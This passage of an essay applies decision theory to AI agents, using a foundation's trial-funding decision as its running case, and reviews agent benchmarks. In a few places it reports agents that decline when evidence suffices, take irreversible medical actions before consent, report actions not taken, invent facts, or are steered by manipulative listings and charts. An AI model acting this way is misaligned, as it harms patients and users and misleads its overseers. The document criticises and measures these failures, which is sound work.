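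A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologist to report a probability for each borderline growth and use those probabilities in the calculation. An agent can do this with less effort than a person. It would remove some of the hidden choices but not all of them, because somebody still has to decide which slides to examine, how closely, and when to stop. Douglas therefore seems right about scientific practice, but Jeffrey's advice is still a good way to limit how much of the decision a report's writer makes for the reader.

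Values can have a role without justifying belief in whatever is convenient. *Values in Science*, a later overview by Douglas, discusses the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. Values play a direct role when someone treats them as reasons to accept a claim, and an indirect role when they only affect how much evidence the claim needs. The foundation's hope for a cure can justify a lower threshold for funding a trial, but it should not raise the 7.5%.

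### When the same agent reports and acts

Jeffrey's solution requires one person to supply the probability and another to decide. An agent that only advises the foundation can follow it by telling the board that the compound has a 7.5% chance of helping people, and the board can compare this with its own threshold. If the agent can also make the payment, it has to use a threshold itself, so Rudner's argument applies to it in full.

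The agent should still record the probability first and then, separately, the decision. The foundation's evidence is too weak for the trial but strong enough for the fee. If the agent stored only "evidence insufficient", another agent reading the note might turn down the fee too.

Douglas's point also applies to agents. Suppose seven of the eight pages clearly copy the press release, but the last might describe a separate experiment. If the agent classifies the last page as a copy, the probability is 7.5%. If it counts the page as independent, with the same likelihood ratio of 4, the probability is 13.5%. The 10% threshold lies between the two, so the classification determines the decision before anyone considers the stakes. An agent that reports only one figure has made this choice for the board. It should report both and explain that they differ because of how the last page is classified.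 It can also add its estimate of how likely that page is to be a copy.

If nobody sets B and C deliberately, the model's training sets them by default. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's estimate of a risk from its decision about that risk. It measures how strongly a model's decisions respond as its estimate of the risk rises, and how far they lean towards caution or boldness. Some models have stable risk attitudes, which differ between models. A foundation that replaced its agent's model could therefore change its funding policy without noticing, even if both models estimated every probability identically.

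The reward used in training may also be a poor guide to the stakes in use. The usual reward sets the loss at 0. Yang and colleagues introduced a penalty for wrong answers, which fits the formula with a gain of 1.

The people who will bear the consequences have the best claim to set the stakes. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a patient's preferences by multiplying the harm of a treatment by how bad the patient considers it, relative to the illness. For someone who has already had a blood clot, the threshold for the risk of another is

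(relative badness of the harm × probability of the harm) / share of clots the drug prevents

Suppose a drug prevents 80% of new clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should take it if the risk of a clot is above 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%. A patient who considers a bleed twice as bad should take it only if the risk is above 5%. At a risk of 4%, the first patient should take the drug and the second should not, even though the evidence is the same. An agent that recommended the drug to both would be substituting its own values for the second patient's.

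The foundation's board should decide what a successful trial is worth and how much money it can afford to lose, but it should not decide alone how much harm is acceptable to the people who would take the compound. An agent can suggest figures and show how they affect the decision, but it should not choose figures without disclosing them to justify what it was about to do.

### Unknown stakes and imprecise probabilities

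A practical objection is that people seldom know B and C. A board can state the price of a trial, but it may have no idea how many units a new treatment is worth. Gouvernet and colleagues accept that people are bad at measuring how much they value outcomes. They also note that the underlying theory requires decision makers to rank every possible result, which they can't always do.

However, the agent usually needs only a rough comparison. Jeffrey pointed out that a choice between two actions depends on the ratios of certain differences in value, and Pauker and Kassirer held that doctors could use their model without exact figures. The agent can work backwards from its probability. At 7.5%, funding the trial is worthwhile only if success would gain more than about 12 times what failure would lose. The board may be able to judge whether it would, even if it can't put a value on either outcome.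 *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* proposes using regret to draw out a decision maker's preferences. The agent could ask, for example, how much worse the board would feel about missing an effective treatment than about wasting the money. If the answers differ enough to change the decision, the board disagrees about values, and more evidence about the compound may not settle that disagreement.

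The probability may be just as uncertain. The foundation's 7.5% depends on an invented figure, that 20% of compounds that work in mice also help people. If the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, this compound's probability of helping people ranges from 4.5% to 10.6%. Jeffrey reported that the leading school of statisticians at the time thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified.

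The agent can often decide without settling on one number. The whole range is above 4%, so the fee is worth paying whichever figure is correct. The range includes the trial's threshold of 10%, so whether the trial is worthwhile depends on the figure. If all values from 10% to 30% are equally likely, the average is still 7.5%, so an agent that has to choose at once should decline the trial. An agent with more time can look for a better figure.

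An agent with imprecise probabilities can also ignore them and choose the action with the least bad worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed such a rule, called minimax. With the foundation's gains and losses, it would reject every trial that could fail, even one with a 99% chance of success, because doing nothing never loses money. Jeffrey called minimax the counsel of extreme pessimism, since it amounts to assuming that any choice will turn out as badly as it can. But he also thought that maximum caution was sometimes wise, and said that nobody had explained when. Such caution is most plausibly wise when losses could be catastrophic, because an agent may know that an outcome would be ruinous without having a sound estimate of its probability.

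### Irreversible harm and harm to others

The formula also works for mistakes an agent can't undo, provided that C includes everything the mistake would destroy, including choices that people could otherwise have made later. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that nobody needs some old files, and that deleting them would gain 1 unit by freeing storage. If a backup exists, a mistake loses only the time needed to restore the files, worth 1 unit, so the threshold is 50% and the agent should delete them. Without a backup, a mistake might lose 99 units, so the threshold is 99% and the agent should keep them.

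Making an action reversible can be more effective than searching for more evidence. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that some files can be deleted, but needs to be 99% confident before deleting them. It would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. If it first copies the files to cheap storage, the threshold falls to 50%, and its existing evidence is sufficient. For similar reasons, an agent can order one component before ordering a thousand, or save a draft instead of sending a message.

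Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A patient with avian flu may die while doctors wait for a trial, which is why GRADE lets panels strongly recommend treatment on weak evidence. A rule that agents should always do nothing when unsure would not account for such losses. The agent should consider which later options each choice, including waiting, would remove.

The formula ignores who receives the gains and losses, which is a problem when acting could harm other people. The foundation's loss of 1 unit covers its money but not any side effects for the trial's participants. If a failed trial would also harm them by the equivalent of 1 unit, C is 2 and the threshold rises to 2/11, or 18%. Even the 13.5% probability that two independent mouse reports would support is then too low to justify the trial.

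Correcting C may not be enough, because many people think it wrong to impose a serious risk on someone without consent, even when the expected benefit to others is larger. The best reply is to use the formula only to choose among actions already permitted by consent, the law and the limits of the agent's authority. An agent that was 99% sure a trial would succeed would still need patients' consent to enrol them. This leaves people to decide moral questions about what is permissible, which an agent can't settle by calculating more precisely.

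### Tiny chances of vast gains

Under the formula, a large enough possible gain can also justify acting on almost no evidence. Jeffrey found this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends searching for knowledge even though the search may fail. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort a failed search would waste, the search is worthwhile even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Jeffrey compared this to Pascal's wager, which defends faith in God by the size of the possible reward. He noted that faith in these arguments means committing oneself to a course of action, which does not require believing the claim.

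Few people object to Socrates' conclusion, but a dishonest applicant could use the same reasoning to exploit the foundation. If an applicant asks for 1 unit and promises a gain of a million, the agent needs to believe the promise is only about one-in-a-million likely to be true before funding it. Promising ten million lowers that threshold tenfold. If the foundation funded a thousand proposals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, it would have a 99.9% chance of losing everything it paid.

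The best response to a proposal that promises a large gain is to assign the gain a lower probability the larger it is. An applicant who benefits from exaggeration can write a larger number whether or not it is true, so the number is almost no evidence for the claim (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Larger gains are also usually rarer. If a gain ten times as large is at most a tenth as probable, raising the promise does not improve the expected value. This removes much of the danger from dishonest proposals, but probabilities are not guaranteed to fall this fast.

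The agent's own estimates also call for caution, because nobody can check whether its one-in-a-million claims are well calibrated without millions of comparable cases. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and an estimate this uncertain can't support a decision that depends on its exact size. The foundation can cap the gain the agent may enter in the formula, or require evidence for the probability from a source other than the applicant.

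Ignoring all tiny probabilities would be a worse rule. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. A one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster would have been worth investigating. Physicists could check this risk, unlike the applicant's promise, because they could calculate whether the reaction was possible using evidence that did not depend on anyone's wish to frighten them.

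## When to search again, ask or decline to act

At 7.5%, the foundation's agent should decline to fund the trial today, but it could look for more evidence first. It can estimate in advance whether the search would be worth the effort.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, leaving out what it costs to learn it. The agent works out what it would do after each possible result, averages the values of those choices, and subtracts the value of deciding now:

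value of information = Σ P(result) × (value of the best action after that result) − (value of the best action now)

If the trial is the only option, the best action at 7.5% is to decline, which has a value of 0. Suppose the agent could find out for certain whether the compound helps people. There is a 0.075 probability that the answer would be yes, in which case the foundation would fund the trial and gain 9 units. Otherwise it would still decline. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.075 × 9, or about 0.68 units, and no other evidence can be worth more to this decision.

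Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a small pilot study in people detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 20% of the time.

1. The probability of a true positive is 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.06, and that of a false positive is 0.925 × 0.2 = 0.185.
2. After a positive result, the probability that the compound helps people is 0.06/0.245, or 24%. That is above the 10% threshold, so the foundation funds the trial.
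3. After a negative result, the probability is 0.015/0.755, or 2%, so the foundation declines.
4. The pilot therefore leads to a gain of 9 with probability 0.06 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.185. Its value is 0.54 − 0.185, or about 0.36 units.

A ninth repetition of the press release would leave the probability at 7.5% and the decision unchanged, so it has no value. Evidence about mice has intermediate value.

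| What the agent could learn | Value in units |
|---|---|
| Whether the compound helps people, for certain | 0.68 |
| The result of the human pilot | 0.36 |
| Whether the compound works in mice, for certain | 0.31 |
| One more independent mouse report, with a likelihood ratio of 4 | 0.14 |
| A ninth echo | 0 |

The pilot is wrong one time in five, yet it is worth more than certainty about mice.

### Why more information can be worth less

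Information theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. With the compound's probability starting at 7.5%, the pilot provides about 0.08 bits on average. If the probability had started at 50%, the same pilot would provide 0.28 bits. But the result would then move the probability to 80% or 20%, both above the threshold, so the foundation would fund the trial either way and the extra information would be worth nothing to its decision.

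*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published 1991) shows that a test has no value if every result leaves the probability on the same side of the action threshold. An action's expected value before the test equals the average of its expected values after the possible results, so an agent that would choose the same action after every result gains nothing by testing. For a choice among several items, *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives the equivalent condition that a measurement helps only if it changes which item looks best.

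Some methods for agents still aim to reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. That works well when all misunderstandings are about equally harmful. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example where it would not, involving a sweet factory whose records contain outdated prices for maltose and glucose syrup. Correcting either price lowers the profit, but only correcting the maltose price changes the best recipe. Asking about glucose syrup would therefore reduce the planner's uncertainty about profit without changing which recipe to use.

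### The stopping rule

An agent should keep searching while an available query could change its decision and the query's expected gain outweighs its drawbacks. The foundation should run the pilot before deciding on the trial if the pilot's drawbacks, including any risk to participants, total 0.2 units, but should decline the trial without a pilot if they total 0.5.

Web searches are so cheap that even a small chance of success can justify one. If a unit is £1 million, a query with a 1% chance of finding a pilot that somebody has already run is worth about £3,600, far more than it costs. But rewording a query that has already returned the same press release several times is worth almost nothing.

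*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that, under the best policy, the expected number of searches is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a search. If each search cost the foundation 0.01 units, the limit would be an average of about 68 searches. A single run can go on for longer and still be rational. The paper describes a case in which each trial either doubles or halves the odds, so a success followed by a failure returns the agent to its original odds, with the same reason to continue regardless of what it has already spent.

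### Looking only one step ahead

Calculating the value of every possible sequence of searches is impractical, so a common shortcut is to value each query as if the agent had to act straight after it. This can make the agent stop too early, as the foundation's case shows. Before its first search, the agent put the probability that the compound helps people at 3.8%. One favourable mouse report would raise this to 7.5%, still below the threshold. A single report therefore could not have changed the trial decision, and an agent looking one step ahead would never have searched.

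Two favourable reports raise the probability to 13.5%, at which funding has an expected value of 0.35. Two independent reports have a 10% chance of both being favourable, so the pair is worth 0.035 units. If each report costs 0.01 and the agent seeks the second only when the first is favourable, the expected cost is about 0.013. The search is therefore worth starting, even though the first report has no value by itself. Web research often works this way, because a page that only names the original study doesn't affect the decision until the agent opens the study.

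Hay and colleagues prove that the short cut of looking only one step ahead can make a system stop searching too early, but never too late. Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy. When no single test is worthwhile, the system ranks the tests and calculates the combined value of the best two, then the best three, and so on. If any of these groups is worthwhile, the system runs the first test and then recalculates. They also cite a 1968 study in which looking one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease, so the short cut is sometimes good enough.

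### Smaller steps and abstention

The agent can also take a smaller step, such as paying the fee to join a later trial, which is worthwhile at 7.5%. Further evidence is less valuable when the agent already has a good fallback. If the foundation can choose either the fee or the trial, the pilot's value falls from 0.36 to 0.27.

An agent that declines to act loses whatever the best available action would have gained. At a probability of 7.5%, declining the trial loses nothing, but at 13.5%, an agent that declined out of general caution would forgo 0.35 units. An agent that declines to act should still report its probability estimate.

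### Asking the person responsible

Asking takes up a person's time and delays the decision, but it can be worth a great deal. For example, the probability is 7.5% if the last of the eight pages is a copy and 13.5% if it describes a separate experiment. If the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, funding the trial now has an expected value of about 0.05 units. If it first asks someone who knows the laboratory, and funds the trial only if the experiment was separate, the expected value is about 0.18 units. Asking therefore adds about 0.12 units, or £120,000 if a unit is £1 million.

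In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, predicts the answers to several candidate questions, and asks the best question only if its expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask until confidence passed a set level, which ignores the stakes. The procedure relies on the model's own probabilities, and it can stop too early because it looks only one question ahead.

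Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter. In each of their benchmark's 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, a simulated staff member knows facts missing from the records. Only some of these facts change the best plan, though the others sound just as important. In one task, the first of two vehicles must be back by 10:00, which changes the routes, and the second by 10:40, which does not. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the similar ones that didn't. On 17 larger tasks, this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, asked roughly 11 questions per task there and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

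An agent also can't rely on people to tell it what it failed to ask about. When 19 volunteers played the member of staff, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary simulated user left out the fact only 7% of the time, so tests with such users can make an agent's questions look better than they are.

When an agent asks a person a question, it should give enough context for them to see what depends on the answer. It should include the claim, the original sources of the evidence, the mismatch between the evidence and the case, and what would change the decision.

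| What to hand over | The foundation's case |
|---|---|
| The claim | The compound helps people: 7.5%, or 13.5% if the last page describes a separate experiment |
| Its roots | One press release behind seven pages; the origin of the last is unclear |
| The mismatch | The evidence is about mice, and the decision is about people |
| What would change the decision | Confirmation of a separate experiment, or a positive pilot in people; more news coverage would not |

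The agent can then ask one specific question, such as whether the board knows who ran the experiment on the last page. A general question like "Is there anything else I should know?" leaves the board to guess what the agent is missing.

### How search agents decide to stop

Shao and colleagues built SeekBench to examine the steps agents take to reach an answer. Three experts labelled more than 1,800 steps in 190 search records. A language model then applied the same labels to 28,493 records from agents based on one 7-billion-parameter model.

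The first measure was grounding, the share of reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports. The highest score was only 0.27, from the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. All the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored lower, even though most gave better answers. The agents were much better at summarising what they had found than at planning the next search. The second measure was recovery from poor results. Refining a query or following up a lead improved the evidence fastest, while repeating a query hardly helped.

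The third measure was whether agents answered when, and only when, the evidence was good enough. Training made premature answers much less common, as described earlier, but it also raised the share of runs in which the agent had good evidence and gave no answer, from 3% to 8.5%. A score that counts both errors improved only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309, where 0 is perfect. The standard for good evidence may also have been too lenient, since trained agents that met it were still wrong about two thirds of the time.

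Other agents search for too long. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from about 54% to 48%, although one small model accounts for more than half of that fall. In a test that varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make, the first search helped most, and accuracy levelled off after about seven while the cost per correct response kept rising.

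In theory, free information can't make decisions worse on average for an agent that weighs it correctly, because the agent can ignore it. On unanswerable questions, the models abstained 89 to 99% of the time when everything they retrieved suggested that no answer existed, but only 16 to 20% of the time when everything seemed to support one. Documents rarely say that something is unknown, and only 13 to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions did, so the models usually retrieved something that looked like an answer. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstentions from 50% to 60% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. These models are old, and newer ones may handle such questions better.

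Searching too little and searching too much may have the same cause. Echoes made Yang and colleagues' agents stop sooner, and the agents in *Synthetic Web* hardly searched more when a false page contradicted true ones. In *DeepStress*, however, GPT-5-mini often used up its searches when its sources looked dubious. Agents that search until they find something resembling an answer would behave in all these ways. A fixed minimum or maximum number of searches would not correct this, because neither depends on what the next search could change.

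### What agents check before they buy

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search and then buy. They built nine imitation marketplaces and wrote requests that each had exactly one best match among the products. Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that steered buyers towards other products, using methods such as sponsored placements and late disclosure of the full price. All the facts in the listings were true, and the agents could access them before paying. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the steering version.

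The agents checked very little before buying. In a set of tasks with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol on its high reasoning setting bought the best product in 90% of the neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs, where it always stopped at the first page. In another test, agents looked at one inferior product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When the researchers moved it to a sponsored place near the top, agents looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Some agents found the best product and then rejected it, most often because they confused the list price with the full price. *AgenticShop* (2026) also reports that shopping agents often stop before opening any product page and search only one platform.

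Li and colleagues then gave agents a fixed written statement of the request and an optional check to use before paying. In the check, the agent considers whether its search was broad enough and whether any missing fact could still change the choice, which is close to the stopping rule above. On the large catalogue, the share of purchases that were the best product rose from 0% to 80%. The check alone achieved 67%, and similar advice in the prompt only 13%. Each of these figures comes from just 15 purchases. On a smaller catalogue, the same additions raised another model's share from 12% to 67% but made runs take 2.6 times as long. The extra time is probably worthwhile when buying a laptop but not a pencil. *CAVEAT* does not account for this, because it counts buying a nearly equivalent product as a failure and gives no credit for time saved.

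### Refunds, medical orders and other actions

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on decisions about refunds, forum posts and encyclopedia edits. The first page usually pointed to the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence was elsewhere, such as in a customer's order history. In the refund tasks, agents visited 27 to 51% of the pages they needed. Hints about where to look raised that share by 16 points on average and the decision score by 11, so agents failed partly because they did not think to look.

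The models' decisions were often better than their reasoning. On the forum tasks, one Qwen model scored 77% for its decisions and 30% for its reasoning. Across all tasks, 12.6% of the records contained invented facts. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives 0.8 points for an acceptable cautious alternative, such as passing the case to a person. When that credit is available, an agent gets the best average score by deciding for itself only if it is more than 80% sure.

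*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models at 240 decision points in the records of 40 real patients. At each point, the model saw only what doctors could have known at the time and had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's condition and propose the next steps. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both omissions and wrong additions, the models' median scores were 48 for evidence, 18 for the patient's condition and 12 for next steps.

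Those scores are not strictly comparable, because choosing items from a visible record is easier than proposing treatment. Other results strengthen the evidence for the gap. After recognising a piece of evidence, models failed to make the linked response 74 to 91% of the time. Three physicians who did some of the same tasks scored 19 points higher than the models on next steps. In a separate evaluation, four models including GPT-5.6 Sol ordered tests and treatments one at a time, and only 11.5% of their actions moved the patient's care forward.

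In other medical tests, agents also stopped or acted too soon. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), models compared doctors' notes with hospital databases and most often erred by finishing before they had collected enough evidence. One model made few errors of other kinds mainly because it often stopped before it could make them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that weaker agents often took irreversible actions before the patient had agreed, and that one sometimes reported actions it had not taken. The best agents asked for confirmation, acted, and then checked the result.

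### Tests of answers and tests of actions

Most tests of search agents score the agent's answers rather than its actions. Shao and colleagues make this criticism of search tests in general, and Ding and colleagues note that even interactive medical tests mostly score the final outcome. Tests that score answers usually don't set a threshold for acting, attach consequences to mistakes or give the agent anyone to ask. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be ready to order washing-machine seals but unfit to delete files that have no backup.

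A test that supplies all the facts can also hide the main weakness, which appears when a model has to ask for them. Tang and colleagues found that 5 to 28% of four models' first plans were impossible to carry out when the models had every relevant fact, compared with 58 to 98% when they had to ask. Scoring only the last plan would have hidden many of these failures because the models could revise rejected plans, whereas an agent may not get a second attempt at a payment or deletion.

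Developers can test an agent's actions by running matched versions of the same task. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) did this with 280 web tasks and found that misleading charts led agents to take the wrong actions the charts suggested and to change their minds more often. A developer could also hide either one decisive fact or one irrelevant fact that sounds important, then record what the agent checks before its first irreversible step. The score should use the gains and losses of the real decision and give the agent credit for asking a useful question.

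Until such tests exist for a given job, a low answer score is a good reason not to let an agent act alone, but a high score is not enough reason to allow it. The foundation could test its agent on past grant applications with known outcomes, removing the document that settled each case to see whether the agent looks for it, asks for it or pays without it.
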